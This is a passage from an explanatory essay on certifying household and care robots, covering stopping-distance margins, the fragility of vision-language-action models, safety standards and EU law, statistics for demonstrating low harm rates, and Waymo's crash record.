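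The table below applies their formulas to the care-home robot, which needs to stay 1.45 m from a person if all the assumptions are right. The last column shows what happens if the designer has not allowed for the problem and the robot keeps only 1.45 m away. This is the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for 0.1 seconds before braking and the person keeps approaching.

| What is wrong | Distance needed | Robot's speed when it hits the person |
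|---|---|---|
| The robot is 10 cm closer than it calculates | 1.55 m | 0.12 m/s |
| The robot is moving 0.1 m/s faster than it measures | 1.60 m | 0.17 m/s |
| A child runs at 3 m/s | 2.36 m | 0.55 m/s |
| A wet floor halves the braking | 2.63 m | 0.62 m/s |
| The sensors miss the person completely | No distance is enough | 1 m/s or more |

Small measurement errors do little harm here, because the robot has almost stopped by the time it touches anyone. The running child and the wet floor do more. A monitor that detected either of them couldn't improve on these figures, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so it could only make the robot more careful afterwards. If the sensors miss someone, the robot doesn't brake at all, and the monitor can't react unless it has its own sensor.

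The braking figure is also hard to set in advance because friction varies, as the pushing experiments showed. A spilled drink could reduce the braking more than the designer allowed for.

Cautious values make the robot slower. When it passes someone 60 cm away, the formula limits it to 0.34 m/s if people move at 1.6 m/s at most. If the designer allows for a child running at 3 m/s, the limit drops to 0.09 m/s, and the robot would take more than half a minute to cover three metres. A maker could set different operating limits for different places and times, such as the higher speed for a storeroom and the lower one for a dining room at visiting time.

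Mitsch and colleagues suggest that designers could also base these values on statistics, for example by setting *V* at two standard deviations above the average speed. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic. If walking speeds followed a bell curve, about one person in 44 would be faster than the assumed maximum, and the proof would not cover them.

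## Certifying robots whose controllers are learned

The monitors described above can supervise any planning program, including a learned controller, which engineers train on data to turn sensor readings into movement. Such a controller is hard to certify because it has no written rules for an assessor to read.

### From a camera image to a motor command

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the counter", and outputs movements. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), developers start with a model that has learned from the internet how pictures relate to text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. This is why VLAs can often handle objects and instructions that weren't in the robot recordings.

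Software cuts each image into small patches and turns the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. The network combines these lists to produce the next movement. Some VLAs generate movements the way chatbots generate sentences, by next-token prediction (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, *Embodied AI*, 2025). Suppose seven numbers describe the next movement of the robot's hand: three for its change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The developer divides the range of each number into 256 steps and gives each step its own token. If the hand can shift by up to 5 cm in either direction, one step is about 0.4 mm. The model picks seven tokens, and ordinary control software converts them into motor commands.

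Other VLAs, including π0, start with random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a smooth series of movements. Two runs from the same image can therefore differ slightly unless the maker fixes the random numbers.

During training, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until the robot's movements resemble the recorded ones. None of these numbers is a rule about knives. The recordings are the nearest thing to a specification, and if no child appears in them, they don't show what the robot should do when a child is at the table.

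With conventional safety software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that meets it and check how much of the code their tests have exercised. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, explains why this approach doesn't work for neural networks. A single test can activate every neuron, so activating them all is little evidence of thorough testing. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, since just 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Formal proofs typically don't scale to networks with millions of neurons.

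An assessor can still specify limits on a VLA's output, such as a top speed, but nobody can fully specify how to clear a table properly. A programmer writing the rules by hand would have the same difficulty, but other people could read those rules and notice that none covered tablets.

### When the camera, layout or wording changes

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs, several of them variants of one another, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. The researchers changed one of seven things at a time, such as the position of the camera watching the scene, the arm's starting position or the wording of the instruction, and measured how often the models succeeded. To change the layout, they moved the target object or added other objects. The table gives the success rates of four of the models.

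| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's start | Layout | Wording | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 26.8% | 4.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 79.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% | 73.0% |

The scores of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 differ by only three points on the unchanged tasks, but by 44 points when the camera moves. An assessor who saw only the ordinary scores could not tell which model was more fragile.

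OpenVLA-OFT did well with reworded instructions partly because it ignored the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and success fell almost to zero because the model tended to carry out the original task. Telling such a robot to leave the tablets alone would therefore be a poor safeguard.

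Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each combination. The model did worse than it would have if the two changes had independent effects. A robot that copes with dim light alone and with a moved mug alone may therefore fail when it faces both.

The researchers moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it up to 75° around the scene. A household robot carries its own cameras, so its view of its arm would rarely change that much. Adding a wrist camera raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after camera changes from 16.8% to 59.7%.

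Developers can fix some of these weaknesses once they know about them. Fei and colleagues retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. On their final benchmark of 10,030 tasks, this raised the success rate after camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the success rate with a new starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The retraining used the same kinds of variation as the test, so these results are weaker evidence about changes that nobody has thought of.

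Newer models vary just as much. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one model's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, and to 67.3% when the layout changed. But *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a model, CamVLA, that worked on a real robot even with a moving, hand-held camera. It still failed in some cases, such as when the object was at the edge of the picture or the arm blocked the view. Sensitivity to camera position is probably solvable, although other sensitivities may remain.

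These figures also measure success rather than safety. A failure may be harmless, as when a robot misses a mug and closes its gripper on air. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a completion rate also counts tasks the robot completed unsafely, for example by brushing a child's face on its way to the counter.

### Inside and outside the safety function

This fragility matters more when the learned part belongs to a safety function. Suppose a VLA chooses the kitchen robot's movements, while a separate conventional program caps its speed and a laser scanner stops it when anything comes too close. The VLA is then outside the safety function. The speed limit holds whatever mistakes the VLA makes, as long as it can't interfere with the program, the scanner or the brakes, so the assessor can concentrate on those parts.

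*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a learned part inside the safety function. A forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and trigger the emergency brake. When a worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise him, so the brake never engages, even though the brake itself may be working perfectly.

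A network that is highly accurate in tests can still be unsafe, because its errors may repeat. Suppose a network checks ten images a second and misses a visible person in one image out of 1,000. With someone always in view, that is 36 misses an hour. A designer could make the robot stop if the network detected a person in any of the last five images, so that only five misses in a row would be dangerous. If misses were independent, this would happen about once in three million years. But a resident asleep under a blanket looks much the same in every image, and a network that misses her once will probably keep missing her. The hourly failure rates behind performance levels don't cover this case, because no component has failed.

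Makers have a good reason to use learned detection anyway. A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a chair, so a robot that relies on a scanner has to stop for both. As Zanella and colleagues' figures showed, an arm could also move much faster if its control system could establish that the arm could only hit a free hand and not a face. If a network is used to establish this, it becomes part of the safety function.

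ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies these uses into four main usage levels. They could apply to a kitchen robot as follows.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the safety function | A network detects people and triggers the stop |
| B | Only in the development of the safety function | A network generates test cases for the stop program |
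| C | Outside it, but able to affect it indirectly | A VLA chooses routes that make the stop necessary more often |
| D | Outside it, with enough separation that it can't affect it | A network on another computer suggests recipes |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but additional methods can cover what they miss. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A network that detects people might reach Class II if its task is narrow enough. A VLA that had to judge whether each movement was safe looks more like Class III, so it is much easier to keep the VLA outside the safety function.

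TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a maker can use it to prepare for certification but can't be certified as conforming to it. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Assessors could check a system against those requirements.

### A gentle movement with a hot drink

Keeping the VLA outside the safety function protects people only from the dangers that the conventional layer measures. Suppose the robot hands the three-year-old a mug of tea, moving an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg at 0.1 m/s. Together, the arm and mug have about 0.02 joules of kinetic energy, less than even the 0.03 joules implied by the contact limit for a face. But a quarter of a litre of tea at 70°C gives off about 35,000 joules as it cools to body temperature. The tea can seriously scald the child even if the robot stays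 within every limit on force, speed and kinetic energy.

This hazard depends on what the object is and who receives it. Perlo and colleagues describe a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table without predicting that the glass will fall. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that an instruction can lead to a dangerous action without containing any harmful language. For example, "Give him his drink" would pass any filter that looks only for threatening words.

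Engineers can use ordinary limits to guard against some hazards that depend on what objects mean to people. For example, they could put a temperature sensor in the gripper and prevent the robot from releasing anything above, say, 45°C except on a high counter. The robot wouldn't need to recognise tea or a child, but it also couldn't hand the woman her tea. No comparable sensor exists for the tablets, because their temperature, weight and shape don't show that she is using them to count her doses.

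Developers can also train the VLA itself to avoid dangerous requests. That should reduce accidents, but it doesn't guarantee that every movement will stay within a set limit. Perlo and colleagues also cite research showing that robots inherit language models' vulnerability to "jailbreaking", in which someone words a request so as to get round the model's safeguards, whereas the wording of a request has no effect on a temperature sensor.

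### Whether present standards can certify such robots

Rueß argues that current safety practice does not support certifying embodied systems that act in the real world. His examples are DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, and ISO 26262, which covers electronic failures in cars. He says such standards assume deterministic behaviour, clearly defined surroundings, a human who can always take over, and a system that doesn't learn after release. A robot that keeps learning in a home meets none of these assumptions.

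A maker can restore some of the conditions that certification usually relies on. It can stop the network from learning after release and fix any random numbers it uses, so that the same inputs always produce the same output. It can also set operating limits to narrow the range of surroundings the robot works in, although a kitchen will still be less well defined than a runway. A human fallback is harder to provide, because an 80-year-old user can't be expected to take over an arm that is about to drop a knife, and a remote operator might react too late.

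Rueß describes systems that learn continuously and form changing groups with other machines, so his argument applies less strongly to a single robot with a fixed neural network. ISO 12100 doesn't require a complete specification of the robot's behaviour, and its procedure works reasonably well when conventional parts enforce the limits. Rueß's argument is strongest for neural networks inside the safety function, because the standards for safety software call for engineers to specify what the software must do and check that it does it.

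He wants continuous assurance rather than keeping such robots in the laboratory. The initial approval would be provisional, and people would keep checking it as the robot and its surroundings change. There are two more detailed proposals for how to do this.

### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes approving a robot for particular uses in particular contexts, then revising those approvals as evidence comes in. It compares this with how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited use and later extends the approval.

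The designers first describe the robot's components, the contexts it should work in, what counts as success in each context, and which variations it should tolerate. They can revise any of this later. Testing has three stages, and a robot can return to an earlier one.

1. In early-phase testing, engineers check the components in a laboratory and build a mathematical model of how the robot will behave.
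2. In transitional testing, they try the robot in real but controlled places and deliberately look for conditions in which it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, people use the robot for its approved purposes under close monitoring. One aim is to find cases in which the robot works as designed but its idea of success differs from the user's.

The last stage could find cases like the tablets, since a test kitchen is unlikely to include a resident who counts her doses on the table.

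Bakirtzis and colleagues work through an example of a drone that shares its delivery area with a ground robot. If the drone loses its radio connection, it has to land where it is, which is dangerous if the robot is underneath. In the model, the drone loses the connection with probability *p*₁ and regains it with probability *p*₂. If the designers assume that these probabilities are equal, the best flight plan succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests showed that they differ, the designers would recalculate.

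A failure rate of up to 7% would be far too high for approval, but a regulator could use the model to set conditions for approval. It might allow the drone to fly only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15, which people can measure before they use the drone in a new district. A suburb might meet that limit when a city doesn't, because concrete buildings weaken the signal. If the city had roofs reserved for landing, the drone could wait on one until the way was clear, and the plan would work whatever the two probabilities were. The wait might be very long, so the designers would have to add the battery to the model.

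*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), a later paper about embodied AI, suggests that a drone could start with daytime flights in rural areas and gain permission to fly in towns or at night as it proved reliable. Regulators could also withdraw permission if its performance got worse. The kitchen robot might start by clearing crockery after everyone has gone to bed, then work while the woman is sitting in the room, and handle hot drinks only after that.

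Evidence from a narrow use may reveal little about a wider one. A thousand quiet nights don't show how the robot behaves around a toddler. The results for paired changes in *LIBERO-Plus* also suggest that a regulator who approves the robot for dim light and separately for a cluttered table would still need to test the two together. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions.

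The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because a robot's software may change after approval, while a drug's molecule does not. Patients consent to a drug trial, but a visiting great-grandson has no say in whether he takes part in a robot's confirmatory testing. The maker would also collect much of the evidence and profit from a wider permit, so somebody independent would have to check the data.

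Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that the necessary tools don't exist yet. Designers need better models of pedestrians and other people, and regulators need standards precise enough to enforce. Without these, they warn, dynamic certification could become a checklist that repeats the present practice of "deploy and monitor", which they think leads to repeated harm. That risk seems real to me, especially if a maker skips the transitional stage to save money. Still, starting with empty rooms is better than approving a robot for a whole household on its first day.

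### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, applies this approach to autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. The maker has to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, including known pitfalls, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. After release, the maker has to track measurements that could show part of the argument was wrong.

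The maker starts with a broad claim, such as that the kitchen robot is acceptably safe when it clears a table, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A few of these smaller claims might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't release hot objects within a child's reach | Tests of the temperature sensor | An insulated mug can be cool outside and full of hot tea |
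| The gripper keeps its hold if the power fails | Bench tests of its spring | The handle may be greasy |
| The speed limiter works even if the VLA crashes | Tests with deliberate crashes | Both may depend on the same power supply |

The last column matters because it is easy to collect evidence for a claim and overlook reasons to doubt it. Rueß describes eliminative induction, in which confidence grows as engineers remove sources of doubt. He also suggests writing countercases, which argue that the system is unsafe. Resolving seven out of nine doubts doesn't mean the robot has a 78% chance of being safe, because one of the remaining doubts may be decisive and there may be a tenth that nobody has written down.

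UL 4600 suits learned controllers because it doesn't require an explanation of every parameter in the network. A maker can combine a force limit, test results for the VLA and restrictions on where the robot is used in a single safety case. This flexibility also makes the safety case harder to judge. Two assessors could disagree about whether 500 test kitchens are enough, and a company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. Rueß adds that safety cases take a lot of manual work and are at most partly formal, and that measuring confidence in them is a major challenge.

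He also suggests using the safety case while the system is running. If a self-driving car has only weak evidence that a traffic light is green, it can gather more before it proceeds. The kitchen robot could likewise weigh a mug when it has only weak evidence that the mug is empty. This would help with doubts the maker has listed, as long as the robot can detect that its evidence is weak.

Dynamic certification and safety cases are compatible. A regulator could require a separate safety case for each use on the approved list, and reject the one for hot drinks while accepting the one for cold crockery.

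### What an update does to the evidence

Both procedures have to deal with software updates. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, engineers can't assume that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change. The paper therefore limits its claims about trustworthiness to a particular robot with particular software, tasks and surroundings.

An update to a learned controller can raise its headline score while making the robot worse at handling some changes in conditions. Fei and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together. Compared with the standard version, its success rate rose from 97.1% to 97.6% on unchanged tasks and from 85.8% to 91.6% under new lighting. But it fell from 37.2% to 30.6% with a new starting position, and from 92.4% to 83.6% with a new background, such as a different tablecloth.

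How much testing the company has to repeat depends on whether the updated network is part of the safety function. If a VLA is outside it, the tests of the brakes, the scanner and the speed limiter remain valid as long as the update doesn't change those parts. The company may still need new evidence about hazards that depend on what an object is, because the new version may put knives in different places. If the update changes a network that detects people, the evidence that the robot will stop for them is out of date.

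Engineers can retest a detector fairly easily by keeping a library of images, including some of people under blankets, and running the new network on all of them. A VLA is harder to retest this way because its movements change what its cameras record next. If the new version reaches for the mug from the left, recordings of the old version reaching from the right don't show what would happen, so the engineers need a simulator or a real robot.

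The process can also be slow and expensive. Rueß mentions reports that changing a single line of safety-critical code in aerospace has cost more than a million dollars. A robot maker facing similar costs might put off an update that would prevent accidents. But a faulty update can reach every robot in a fleet overnight. A sensible compromise would be to release each update to a few closely monitored robots first, much as in dynamic certification.

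Robots that keep learning in the homes where they work are even harder to certify. After a few months, no two would have quite the same controller, so test results from one would be uncertain evidence about another.

### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines for homes as well as factories. Makers may assess most machinery themselves, but a safety component needs an outside assessment if its behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A machine with such a system built in also needs an outside assessment, but only of that system. A VLA that chooses movements behind a conventional speed limiter therefore wouldn't trigger this rule, but a learned detector that stops the robot could.

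The regulation also requires makers to consider how self-evolving behaviour may foreseeably develop after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. An assessor can measure the movement space, but it is much less clear what a task includes, such as whether clearing a table includes tidying away tablets.

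The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover networks that learned their behaviour in training and no longer change. Under the narrower reading, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by freezing its detector, even though a frozen detector can miss a person under a blanket just as easily as one that keeps learning.

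Under the regulation, a digital change, such as a software update, can count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out responsible as a manufacturer. The definition excludes changes the original manufacturer planned, so a manufacturer that expects to update its robots has to cover those updates in its own risk assessment.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to apply its full rules for high-risk systems to AI in machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to it directly. The reason given in the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, is that applying both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules might lead to overlaps. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's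 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a page that reproduces the amending articles, shows that these must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. According to the EUR-Lex text, member states should also be able to allow real-world tests of such systems under a set framework, which could give transitional testing a legal basis.

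Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The unions are right that nobody can yet check whether the new requirements will be as strong. But the same regulation postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products until 2 August 2028, so those rules would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed in Section A.

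Ståhl and Romani also say that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. This is fair for matters such as training data quality, but it overlooks the rules on self-evolving systems. One complaint in their forklift example is that no record shows why the system missed the worker. The Regulation's duty to record safety-related decisions should help with that if the authorities count the forklift's detector as self-evolving.

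## How much testing would establish a low rate of harm

Safety cases and provisional approvals both need evidence about how often a robot hurts people. The most direct way to get it is to run robots for a long time and count the injuries. A short trial can measure how often a common injury happens, but safety engineers aim for rates so low that a trial may end with no injuries at all.

### The rule of three

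Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and that one hour has no effect on the next. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure is *e*^(−*λn*). If engineers observe *n* clean hours, they can rule out any rate that would have made such a record unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a probability below 5%, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

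*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, which gives *λ* = −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

To show that a kitchen robot fails dangerously at most once in a million hours, its maker therefore needs three million hours without such a failure. (Once in a million hours is also the highest rate that performance level d allows for a safety function.) One robot running day and night would take about 340 years. A thousand robots could finish in about four months if they ran continuously, but would need just over four years if they worked two hours a day in people's homes.

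Any failure during the test makes it longer.

| Dangerous failures during the test | Hours needed to show 1 per million hours | Hours needed to show 1 per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million (340 robot-years) | 30 million (3,400 robot-years) |
| 1 | 4.7 million (540 robot-years) | 47 million (5,400 robot-years) |
| 3 | 7.8 million (890 robot-years) | 78 million (8,900 robot-years) |

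A robot that meets the required rate can easily fail such a test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is half the permitted maximum, it has a 22% chance of getting through three million hours without a failure. Even if its rate is a tenth of the maximum, it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once.

### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

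Engineers also fix faults as they find them, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this kind of improvement using data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

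Speeding up the tests helps only in special cases. A system that receives one input a day could meet the target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a robot's controller makes many decisions a second, and physical events, such as a mug sliding across a table, can't be sped up for a test.

These arguments are decisive for aircraft, but a household robot's target of one failure per million hours is 10,000 times less demanding. Butler and Finelli class such rates as "moderate reliability". Three million hours of testing would be expensive, but a large company could manage it.

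In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. In 2013, the country had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries on its roads per 100 million miles driven.

| What the test has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
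| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish the cars' safety through test-driving alone before selling them.

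Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have about a 45% chance of failing the simplest test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death.

### How earlier evidence changes the sum

The rule of three treats the robot as a sealed box about which nobody knows anything in advance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a clean record then implies about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability of getting through another *t* hours after *n* clean ones is

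∫*e*^(−*λ*(*n*+*t*)) d*λ* / ∫*e*^(−*λn*) d*λ* = *n* / (*n* + *t*)

where both integrals run over every possible rate from zero upwards. After three million clean hours, the robot therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next three million. For a 99% chance, it would need 297 million clean hours first.

Engineers usually have some evidence before testing begins, such as proofs about the speed limiter, bench tests of the brakes or years of experience with a similar arm. If this evidence justifies as much confidence as *b* clean hours would, the upper bound becomes 3/(*b* + *n*). A maker whose earlier evidence is equivalent to two million clean hours needs only one million more to show a rate of at most one per million.

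The two million is hard to justify. If the similar arm has worked only in warehouses, the evidence may be worth almost nothing in a kitchen, and one million clean hours alone can support a claim no stronger than three per million hours. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood asked how Airbus had gone from a required failure probability of one in a billion per flight to claiming that it had been achieved. Strigini argues that setting out the probabilities formally can show that such a claim is outlandish, and that a similar but more modest claim may still be provable. He also points out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, so a system can be very reliable even when nobody could have demonstrated it beforehand.

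Physical limits are the most useful kind of earlier evidence. If a robot's motors can't press hard enough to break a bone, its maker doesn't need millions of hours of testing to show that it won't break bones by pressing. The maker can then focus the trial on hazards that a force limit doesn't cover, such as hot tea and tablets.

### Rare, varied failures and changing homes

How much a maker learns from a failure depends on how many causes there are. Suppose a robot injures someone once in a million hours, always because of the same faulty sensor. Three million hours of use would probably reveal the fault, and fixing it would remove the whole risk. Now suppose there are 1,000 causes, each responsible for one injury in a billion hours. The total rate is the same, but after three million hours the maker would have seen only about three of the causes, and fixing them would reduce the rate by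 just 0.3%.

In the program that Butler and Finelli analysed, each fix cut the failure probability by about three-quarters on average. Homes are probably more like the second case, because they contain so many unknown scenarios.

The calculation is also valid only if the test hours resemble the hours of use. A thousand hours in each of 3,000 kitchens would be much better evidence about a new kitchen than three million hours in ten kitchens. Even then, homes change, for example when a baby starts crawling or a resident's eyesight gets worse, so a robot with a clean record may later face hazards it has never encountered.

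Software updates cause a similar problem because they can void earlier evidence. A thousand robots working two hours a day log about 60,000 hours in a month. If the maker changes the controller every month and can't carry any evidence over, the most it can ever show is that the robots fail less than once per 20,000 hours.

Simulation can provide more hours of testing. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator in which researchers ran about 6,000 tests of Autoware Universe, a driving program. They estimated that it would crash once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A rate that high is easier to measure than a low one. The researchers also gave the program the exact position of everything around it, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by mistakes in perception. For a household robot, the results would depend on how well the simulator modeled physical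 contact, which is the hardest part to simulate, and on whether anyone had thought to include situations such as a woman counting her tablets.

### What robots' success rates show

Most published results for general-purpose robots measure how often they complete a task. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

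The second figure has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 51% to 71%. That interval is too narrow for predicting success on new tasks, because the 100 episodes came from only ten tasks. In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, the test contains only ten independent results, and the interval runs from about 31% to 91%.

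These results, like the test scores of learned controllers, measure how often a robot completes its task, not how often it injures someone. A robot that packs 50 parts an hour with 96% success fails twice an hour. It could still meet a limit of one injury per million hours if no more than one failure in two million injured anyone.

A higher success rate may therefore do little for safety. Raising the rate from 96% to 99% removes three-quarters of the failures, but if the remaining quarter includes all the dropped knives, the injury rate stays the same. A safety assessor needs to know what happened in each failure, how close people were, and whether anything went wrong during the successes.

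### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are the best-measured robots in open environments. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
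| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The figures include every crash of each kind in which something struck a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. According to Waymo's summary, the latest paper covers 56.7 million miles, with 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

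Comparing crash rates rather than totals matters because Waymo's fleet is growing. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crashes per mile had fallen.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. They leave out freeways, divide by the miles people drove there, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. This correction raises the human injury rate, but Waymo's rate is still about 74% lower without it.

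### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used a different method. Companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes, which involved several companies, met this standard.

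Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. This is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is good evidence that the overall improvement is real, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

The results for individual cities and for cyclists are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Only three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, so Teoh and colleagues could conclude only that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was somewhere between 62% lower than the human rate and 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger data set is much more reassuring, with 9 crashes that injured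 cyclists compared with 65 expected at the benchmark rate.

The human benchmarks also differ. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of area, since Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, below both benchmarks, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which benchmark is fairer.

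### What the critics say

Some critics object to using the average driver as the benchmark for Waymo. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo with people driving newer cars, and found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

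Empty cars also complicate the injury figure, because they have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty when they crashed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbags have fallen as much as crashes with injuries. That is a good reply, but it doesn't establish how much empty cars affect the injury figure.

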